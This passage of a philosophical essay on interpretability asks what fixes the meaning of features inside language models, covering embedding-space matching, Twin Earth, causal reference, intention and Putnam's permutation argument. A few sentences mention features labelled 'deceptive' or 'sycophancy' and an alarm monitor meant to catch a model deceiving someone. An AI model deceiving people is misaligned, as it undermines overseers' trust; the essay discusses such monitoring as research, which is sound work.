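Diet belongs to both of the more similar pairs in space *A*, and Y does in space *B*, so Y should be diet. Z is more similar to Y than X is, so Z should be medicine and X football. If we count each pair once, this pairing scores

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.90

Swapping medicine and football lowers the score to 0.81, and the other four pairings score even lower. But if diet were equally similar to medicine and football in both spaces, the swap would be an automorphism and wouldn't change the score. So matching works because the similarities are uneven. In a regular arrangement, such as seven equally spaced points on a circle, several pairings would fit equally well.

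Twenty clusters have 190 similarities between them and about 2.4 quintillion possible pairings. With so many similarities, a wrong pairing is unlikely to fit as well as the right one. Dar only conjectures that the similarities identify the pairing uniquely, but the results support this. Because two models' similarities never agree exactly and the clusters vary between attempts, the method repeats the process 30 times and combines the results.

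### From captions to photographs

Schnaus and colleagues extended this approach to models that process different kinds of data. They tried to match seven image models with three language models, using photographs and captions without information about which caption described which photograph. The average rank of the correct match, as a fraction of the candidates, was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for Dar's method. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned photographs, scored 0.0006. Their matching was therefore far better than chance but still coarse.

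The match was still good enough to be useful. When Schnaus and colleagues used the matched spaces to sort pictures into ten categories, they were right 47.4% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The method also worked when the photographs and captions came from unrelated collections, although the average rank rose to 0.236. The researchers think the match is coarse because images and text share a broad arrangement of topics but differ in their details.

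Matching worked best when the two spaces had similar geometry. But the usual measures of this similarity require known pairs, and Schnaus and colleagues say they can't yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match. They assessed their own matches by checking them against the correct pairs.

### Where the first labels come from

If we already know what the vectors in one space are about, a translator lets us label the vectors in another. Let *F* be the translator and *A* the assignment that labels the target space. The label for a vector *x* in the source space is then

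*A*(*F*(*x*))

Suppose we swap the labels "medicine" and "football" throughout the target space. Every label in the source space changes in the same way, to π(*A*(*F*(*x*))). The translator remains exactly as accurate, because its training didn't use the labels. Matching therefore transfers an assignment from one space to another, but it can't show that the first assignment was right. In these experiments, people knew what the vectors in the target space were about because they could read the passages.

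Adding more spaces doesn't change this, even if they all agree. The photographs used to train an image model have a causal connection to the world, because real objects helped to produce them. Any help this connection gives in establishing meaning doesn't come from the pattern of relations alone.

Matching could still catch some labelling mistakes. Suppose researchers swap the names "honest" and "deceptive" in one model but get them right in another. If the two features have different enough relations to the rest of each model, matching the models would reveal that the names are inconsistent. The researchers would then have to find out which model has the wrong names. If they had swapped the names in both models, matching wouldn't reveal the mistake.

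### Two models with the same structure

Exact agreement between two structures doesn't settle what they are about either. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. When people there say "water", they seem to be talking about that liquid. Block adapts the example to two teenagers, one on each planet, who are physical duplicates. Each thinks "Michael Jackson struts", but they are thinking about different singers. If only the Michael Jackson on Earth struts, only the Earth teenager's thought is true.

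We can do the same with language models. Suppose each planet has a city called Dallas, and people on both planets have written exactly the same texts. Engineers on each planet train a model on these texts in the same order, from the same starting weights. The two models are then identical, including their circuits and responses to interventions. After training, the Dallas on Earth floods and the one on Twin Earth doesn't. Both models print "The streets of Dallas are dry". If we read each sentence as people on that planet would, it is false on Earth and true on Twin Earth.

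| View | Do the "Dallas" features have the same meaning? | What determines which city they are about? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is only an internal role | Yes | Nothing that belongs to their meaning |
| Meaning has an internal and an external part | Only in part | The external part |
| Roles extend into the world | No | The part of the role outside the model |
| Models refer only by resemblance | Yes | Nothing, since both cities fit equally well |

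Someone who accepts the first view can consistently say that the features mean the same thing and that reference is a separate matter. But then "This feature means Texas" means only that the feature has the same role as our concept of Texas. We can't use the label alone to determine which place the feature is about, or whether the model is right about that place.

Block prefers the second view. The internal part, called narrow meaning, is the role, and the external part covers reference and truth. Narrow meaning still helps determine reference, because it determines what a word would refer to in each setting. For example, everyone uses the word "I" by the same rule, but it refers to a different person for each speaker. The features in both models would therefore have the same narrow meaning, and we would need to know which planet a model came from to tell which Dallas its features were about.

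Gilbert Harman held the third view, that a concept's role includes its connections with objects through perception and action. The two models' features would then have different roles even though the models are identical inside. Interpretability researchers who examined only the network would see only part of each role. Block argues that this view may differ from the second only in wording, since we could divide Harman's roles into a part inside the person and a part outside.

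Søgaard's sixth position avoids the problem in the last row by allowing communication to contribute to reference. But Søgaard also uses identical models to argue against the view that only chatbots refer. Suppose that fine-tuning turns a language model into a chatbot without changing any of its weights. It seems absurd to say that the chatbot understands language but an identical copy from before fine-tuning doesn't. This argument is persuasive about understanding but less so about reference, because the models on Earth and Twin Earth could understand language equally well and still refer to different cities.

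Baggio and Murphy would presumably reject the question, since they don't think a model's words refer to anything. The difference between the planets would then lie in the people who read the output.

The same case shows why critics say a role theory leaves reference and truth unexplained. Jerry Fodor imagined someone claiming that the question "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means "Find out whether the sentence 'Napoleon won at Waterloo' is in a certain library book". That would make it a question about a book. Rules that only link symbols to each other don't connect any of them to Napoleon, however many symbols there are. Block accepts that roles alone can't explain what language is about and leaves this to the external part of meaning.

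Fodor and Ernest Lepore then ask what connects the two parts, and why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions has to answer this, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning. That is fair, but the difficulty remains, because if nothing restricts which truth conditions can go with a role, a word with the role of "Texas" could refer to California. Block leaves open what the external part is and suggests that a causal theory of reference might explain it.

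## Can causal contact, use or naturalness fix the assignment?

A causal theory of reference appeals to where the words in a network's training text came from, which is not part of the network's internal structure. For example, people have long used "Texas" for one place and "California" for another. Other theories appeal to what a system succeeds at, what a speaker intends, or which properties are most natural to mean. Any of these theories might rule out a permuted assignment, but to be useful in interpretability, a theory would also have to rely on facts that researchers can discover.

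### Words with a history

Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke, who has just read the same sentence in an unreliable article, texts it to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model is more like the ants or more like Luke. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so his beliefs can't be what connects the word "Peano" to Peano.

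According to externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word's history connects it to what it refers to. Someone gave Peano his name, others learned it from them, and the chain of uses eventually reached Luke. Putnam gave the example of people who can't tell an elm from a beech. They still refer to elms when they say "elm" because their community uses the word for elms and has experts who can tell the difference.

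A common argument that language models' words don't refer is that the models receive only strings of symbols, and nobody can work out what a symbol refers to from its form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. If a model learns "Peano" from the same article as a person did, its word has the same history as the person's, whether or not the model has any access to that history. They think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to our speech community in the right way, and they leave that question open.

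If they are right about history, it excludes the reading on which Haiku's word "Dallas" refers to Oakland. Nobody could find this history in the weights, since the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth have different histories. But developers have the training text, and anyone can ask English speakers what they use "Dallas" for.

### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. The argument starts from what makes a good explanation. John had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, a complication that only untreated syphilis causes. José and Maryan had neither. The syphilis explains why John developed paresis and they didn't, because it is a difference between him and them.

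In the same way, history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to the different liquid on Twin Earth, which played no part in the history of our word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because whenever someone used the word in the presence of water, oxygen was present too.

Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists does not by itself settle what "water" refers to, because chemists who are near water are also near oxygen. If we counted only what chemists say about pure samples in scientific discussions, we would have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses. Chemists also vary in what they count as water, depending on how much the isotope mixture matters to their experiment.

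This is a good objection to the claim that history is enough to fix the assignment, but it doesn't support the permuted assignment for Texas and California, because their names have separate histories. The objection matters more for things that always occur together. For example, everyone who has been in Dallas has also been in Texas, and Quine's proxy for Harry, the rest of the universe, was presumably also present when Harry was named.

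Ostertag adds that Kripke required an intention as well as a history: each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous person used it for. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, so your use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but doubts that models can have them.

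### From words to internal states

Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about the words a model prints, not the internal states that interpretability researchers want to understand. Even if the history of their use gives "Dallas" and "Austin" their usual meanings, the "Texas" features that the model uses to get from one to the other could still stand for California.

To exclude this, we could again assume that a state stands for the same thing as the word it produces. Researchers can check which word that is, and the word's history then determines what the state refers to. But externalism about words doesn't include this assumption, and someone could reply that the state represents the *word* "Texas" instead of the place. The assumption also doesn't easily cover a feature like "sycophancy", which may be active in many conversations where nobody uses that word.

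New names raise a related difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him. Similarly, a direction in a network's activation space has no history of reference to inherit, because no community has ever used it to refer to anything.

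Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's theory in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) might apply more directly to internal states. They suggest that a system can refer to the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of the information that a model associates with a feature came, through many writers, from the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature would refer to the bridge. Researchers could test this by tracing which training texts shaped the feature, though that would be difficult in a large model.

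Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that this gives the wrong result for shared names, because a model has one vector for "Muhammad" however many people have the name. If the boxer is the main source of information associated with that vector, the model would refer to the boxer even when its output gives another Muhammad his credit score. The objection is fair for the vector a model starts with, but later layers adjust that vector to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT in which different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. A causal theory could therefore assign a different source to each cluster.

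### Correspondences that a system exploits

Another approach starts from what a network does. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things outside so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees with Newman that such correspondences are too easy to find. They can establish meaning only if the system exploits them, which requires two things:

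- Causal sensitivity: the relations among the internal states affect later processing.
- Success relevance: the system succeeds at its tasks because these relations match the relations outside.

Suppose slight differences in colour between your neurons happen to match some relation among things in your surroundings. The match doesn't give the neurons any meaning, because nothing in your brain responds to their colour. Or suppose a frog's brain does respond to distances between patterns of neural activity, and these distances match those between asteroids in a remote galaxy. This match doesn't give the patterns meaning either, because it doesn't help the frog do anything.

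Interventions can show that a model's output is causally sensitive to its internal states. Williams describes a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some language models get from a country's name to its capital's by adding a vector. When the researchers took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the state for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing", and when they added it to the state for "Somalia", the model tended towards "Mogadishu". The added vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated, but relations between vectors seem to affect what these models write.

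Success relevance is harder to establish because we first have to decide what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and most still write "Warsaw". A model that also writes "Warsaw" has failed if its task was to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task was to predict what people write.

Williams uses the model's training to decide between these tasks. In biology, the task is whatever explains why a disposition survived. Frogs snap at small black things in the air. Evolution kept this disposition because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next piece of text, even when the most likely continuation is false. Many developers then train the model on human judgements of its answers, and people often prefer an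 answer because it is true. Such a model's success can therefore depend on facts about Poland.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, also gives human feedback an important role in connecting models to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that models already produce text that seems meaningful before they receive any human feedback. Williams allows that even a model that only predicts text might represent the real capitals as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then change the answer.

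### Could the test tell world from words?

Williams proposes changing a model's internal geometry to find out whether the model exploits facts about the world or only patterns in text. These sometimes differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. We could move the internal states closer to the real relation between countries and capitals, or closer to the pattern of words, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

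In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the models' internal states for cities towards or away from their true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. But the researchers didn't try the same thing with patterns of words. They also measured success by the true answers, although both models had learned only to predict text.

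Even a complete version of the experiment couldn't exclude a permuted assignment, because we can permute the distances along with the cities. If we exchange Warsaw with Beijing, the permuted relation gives Beijing the distances that Warsaw really has, and vice versa. Any change to the model that improves the match with the real distances therefore improves the match with the permuted ones by the same amount. Williams notes that the proposed experiment works only if the two structures don't correspond perfectly, but the real and permuted distances do correspond perfectly.

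The demand for an explanation can exclude the permuted assignment. People who rated the model's answers preferred "Warsaw" because of facts about Warsaw and Poland, and we don't need the permuted distances to explain their ratings. This is a good reason to reject the permuted assignment, but it assumes that ordinary distance is the relation that explains the ratings.

Interpretability can supply only part of the evidence for this theory. Researchers can intervene on a network to find out what its later layers respond to, but they can't tell from the weights why training reinforced an answer. In principle, two developers could arrive at the same weights, one by rewarding likely text and the other by rewarding true answers. We would have to look at the developers' records to know what counts as success for each model.

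### Models that see and act

Williams concentrates on text-only models, but most leading models now also accept images, many can act by using software, and some control machines. Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system that connected a language model to a robot. If you told it that you had spilled your drink, it could find a sponge and clean up the spill. A robot whose "sponge" state made it fetch a can would not clean up the spill. So this kind of success depends on sponges and not only on what people write about them.

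Action would also help rule out the mirrored reading of the Karel robot's world, which only the researchers' conventions excluded. A real robot might have to reach a sponge on its left. Some internal state makes it turn left, and it gets the sponge. If we say the state means "turn right", we have to explain why the robot succeeds by doing the opposite of what the state represents. We could avoid this by saying that the sponge is on the robot's right, but we can see that it's on the left.

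Researchers can observe nearly everything this argument depends on. They can record what the camera shows, which states are active, what the robot does and whether it succeeds. They can also repeat all of this as often as they like, which they can't do with the original training.

Perception alone doesn't always settle what an internal state stands for. A state that is active when the camera shows something red is also active when the image file contains certain numbers, so it could stand for the red thing or for the numbers. Action narrows the choice, since cleaning up a spill takes a real sponge, not a picture of one. But a model that only operates a web browser acts on pages and files, and it may complete a task about Texas without affecting anything in Texas.

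It is also unclear how much perception and action would help with the labels that matter most for safety, such as truth and deception. We can't point a camera at either as we can at a sponge, so researchers would still depend mostly on language and on what they know about how the model behaves.

### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even a causal connection isn't enough to give words meaning. They argue that words need a speaker with intentions, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

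Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could have indefinitely many meanings, so something about the speaker has to select a language and its conventions.

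These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. She implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing the first concept causes her to say "bat". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model can't have such intentions because it handles only numbered pieces of text. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates which of these they encode.

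They also argue that a model uses the same vector for "bat" in both senses. As with "Muhammad", they overlook what happens in later layers. If a model has separate states for the animal and the equipment, and one of them causes it to write "bat", it has something quite similar to Sita's implicit intention. Interpretability is a good way to look for it.

But this wouldn't settle what the state is about, because we would still need to explain what makes Sita's own concept a concept of an animal. If we exchange the contents of her concepts along with the meanings of her words, her intention changes too, and it still explains what she says. An intention can give a word the content of a thought only if the thought already has content. The states that interpretability researchers want to label correspond to the thought rather than the word, so an appeal to intention doesn't explain how those states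 get their content.

### A language with the same text

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases is very close to a permutation test. It targets Lederman and Mahowald's suggestion that a model's sentences could inherit their meaning as photocopies do, without any intentions in the machine. Because a model often writes new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald also require it to be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, in the sense that a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

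Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would presumably learn the same weights and give the same answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

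The condition about statistics is hard to meet by changing the meaning of a single word. If people used "dogs" for bridges and left the rest of English alone, they would stop writing "Dogs bark". But by the permutation theorem, every sentence in a permuted language keeps its truth value, so its speakers could write exactly what we write. English\* is therefore easiest to imagine as a permuted English. An externalist might doubt that such a language is possible if dogs still cause people to say "dog". But if it is possible, we couldn't tell from any feature of the model which language its training text was in.

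Lederman and Mahowald could accept all this. A photocopier would also print the same marks in either community, but we would still say that each copy means what its original means. The two models would then have the same weights but different meanings, because different people wrote their training texts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that we can learn so much from the outputs of language models, even if those outputs are meaningless, because we treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we naturally choose the reading of "bats" that teaches us something. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. A feature's label could be useful in the same way. An alarm based on a feature labelled "deceptive" would still be worth having if it went off when the model was deceiving someone, even if the feature itself meant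 nothing.

### The best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationism is a less demanding theory of intentions that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out.

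Explaining a falling apple by its desire to reach the ground is easy, but it lets us predict almost nothing new. When we explain why a friend buys coffee by their desire for coffee, we can also predict that they won't want more after three cups. A complete physical account of the friend would be more accurate, but nobody could use it.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a case that language models have attitudes too. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we assume the model believes this, we can easily predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. Deriving the same prediction from the weights would be enormously difficult. If a model has intentions, they would also explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre, because the model could have intended to use the name for him.

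This theory can reject a permuted assignment as inconvenient. Suppose one person says that a model believes Austin is in Texas. Another says that the model uses "Texas" to refer to California, and believes that a permuted version of the "in" relation holds between Austin and California. Both can predict what the model will write equally well. But the second person has to translate into the permuted vocabulary and back each time, so their explanation is harder to use.

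This makes the second explanation inconvenient, but only for someone who starts from our vocabulary. Whether it also makes the explanation false depends on whether we accept interpretationism. Interpretationists could argue that belief is nothing more than what a good explanation attributes, so there is no further fact that a convenient explanation could get wrong.

A more practical limitation for interpretability is that the theory assigns content to the whole system, while a researcher who labels a feature has to assign content to a part. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a belief doesn't need to correspond to a particular internal state, because the pattern in the system's overall behaviour is enough. We could therefore have excellent evidence that Haiku believes Austin is in Texas without knowing which features, if any, stand for Texas.

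### Some properties are easier to mean

David Lewis suggested a different constraint in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He called properties natural when they mark real similarities between things. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things after it. Under this constraint, if two interpretations fit what people say equally well, the one whose properties are more natural is better. Philosophers call this theory reference magnetism. Wolfgang Schwarz has argued that Lewis didn't hold the theory himself and offered it only to people who shared some of Putnam's assumptions.

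Lewis measured how natural a property is by how long a definition it needs, starting from the most basic properties in nature. We can see the idea by comparing "located in" with the relation that replaces it when we exchange Texas and California. Call the new relation "located\* in". Then *x* is located\* in *y* if and only if one of these is true:

- *y* is Texas and *x* is located in California.
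- *y* is California and *x* is located in Texas.
- *y* is some other place and *x* is located in *y*.

The permuted relation needs a longer definition, so the usual one is the better candidate under reference magnetism. The same reasoning applies to an example in Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, where a permuted interpretation makes "dog" true of the number 2. Every sentence keeps its truth value, but "dog" now stands for a much less natural property than being a dog.

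The length of a definition depends on which terms we treat as basic. If our basic relation were "located\* in", we would need three clauses to define "located in". Lewis answers that nature, not our vocabulary, determines which terms are basic. Without this claim, a preference for short definitions would only be a preference for our own language.

Naturalness and causal history exclude different exchanges, so the two proposals can support each other.

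| Exchange | Does causal history exclude it? | Does naturalness exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and California, with "located in" changed to match | Yes | Yes |
| Left and right, in a mirrored world | Yes | No |
| Each thing and the rest of the universe | Doubtful | Yes |

Naturalness can't rule out the mirrored assignment, because turning left is no more natural than turning right and nothing else in the mirrored world needs a longer definition. More generally, an automorphism leaves the relations unchanged, so they remain just as natural. Naturalness may also fail to rule out exchanging "true" with "false" and "and" with "or", since it is hard to see why "and" would be more natural than "or".

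Interpretability researchers can't find naturalness inside a network, but they can use it to justify some of their choices. For example, Gauderis and colleagues' preference for short explanations would favour the true labels if short definitions are a sign of naturalness and natural properties are easier to mean. However, a network might track natural properties that people have no word for, and the best assignment could then look long and awkward to us.

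### Twisting the word "there is"

Most supporters of Lewis apply naturalness to predicates, such as "dog" or "located in". Sud proves that this isn't enough, because we can also reinterpret logical words.

Suppose our language can't express some claim *p*, just as a language without the word "know" presumably couldn't express the claim that someone knows that grass is green. There is a condition that everything meets if *p* is true and nothing meets if *p* is false. No predicate in our language expresses this condition, because we could use such a predicate to express *p*. We now give "there is" a twisted meaning, so that it works normally with every other condition, but combining it with this one produces the claim that monkeys fly.

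The twisted interpretation changes "there is" only for conditions that the language can't express. No sentence in the language contains such a condition, so every sentence means what it meant before, and nobody will notice the difference. The names and predicates are also unchanged. The twisted interpretation therefore fits what we say, uses equally natural predicates, and agrees with any causal theory about names.

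In a second result, Sud also changes the meaning of a predicate. If a word like "unicorn" couldn't be true of anything, Sud assigns it a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have, then adjusts the logical words so that every sentence keeps its meaning. Sud concludes that anyone who relies on reference magnetism should accept that logical words can also have more or less natural meanings, not that reference magnetism is wrong.

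These examples are even more remote from practice than the exchange of Texas and California, because they differ only in cases the language cannot describe. For a network, they matter mainly as a warning that we can fix what the names and predicates in an explanation mean and still leave its logical operations open to reinterpretation.

### Just more theory

Putnam had a general reply to proposals of this kind, which he first gave in the late 1970s. Suppose that we try to exclude the permuted assignment by adding a causal constraint:

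"Texas" refers to whatever causes people to use the word "Texas" in the right way.

Putnam pointed out that this is another sentence, and that we can reinterpret it along with the others. Let "causes\*" be the permuted version of "causes", so that

*x* causes\* *w* if and only if π⁻¹(*x*) causes *w*

If we add the sentence "Texas causes people to use the word 'Texas'", it is still true when "Texas" refers to California and "causes" means causes\*. Since Texas causes people to use the word, California causes\* them to use it. The same thing would happen if we added a sentence about success, intention or naturalness. Putnam called any such addition "just more theory".

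Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a sentence that describes it. A causal theory requires the right causal connection to exist between a word and its referent, not merely that the sentence "There is such a connection" come out true. Under the permuted assignment, "Texas" refers to California, which doesn't have the right causal connection to people's use of the word. The assignment therefore fails, even though we could reinterpret our description of the failure. Similarly, if naturalness limits what words can mean, it does so even for people who have never heard of naturalness or don't believe in it.

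Putnam would still ask why causation determines reference and causation\* doesn't. If the answer is that "reference" is our word for a causal relation, we have relied on what our words mean to explain how they mean anything. Lewis could answer that we don't have to choose the relation, because the world already contains it. Putnam thought a relation that selected itself this way would be close to magic.

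Lewis seems to be right about what the proposals say. A map of a coastline is accurate if it matches the coast, and printing "This map is accurate" in the corner doesn't affect whether it does. But this doesn't show that any of the proposals is true. And a constraint that holds without our knowing it does little to help someone decide whether to trust a monitor.

Putnam's challenge is also more general than the one interpretability researchers face. It puts all language in doubt at once, including the words "cause", "Texas" and "California". A researcher who asks whether a feature stands for Texas or California is already using English and can take its words in their ordinary sense. The researcher can then check which state the feature is causally connected to through the training text, the inputs and the model's actions. If all three connect it to Texas, the researcher can accept that label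 without first answering Putnam.
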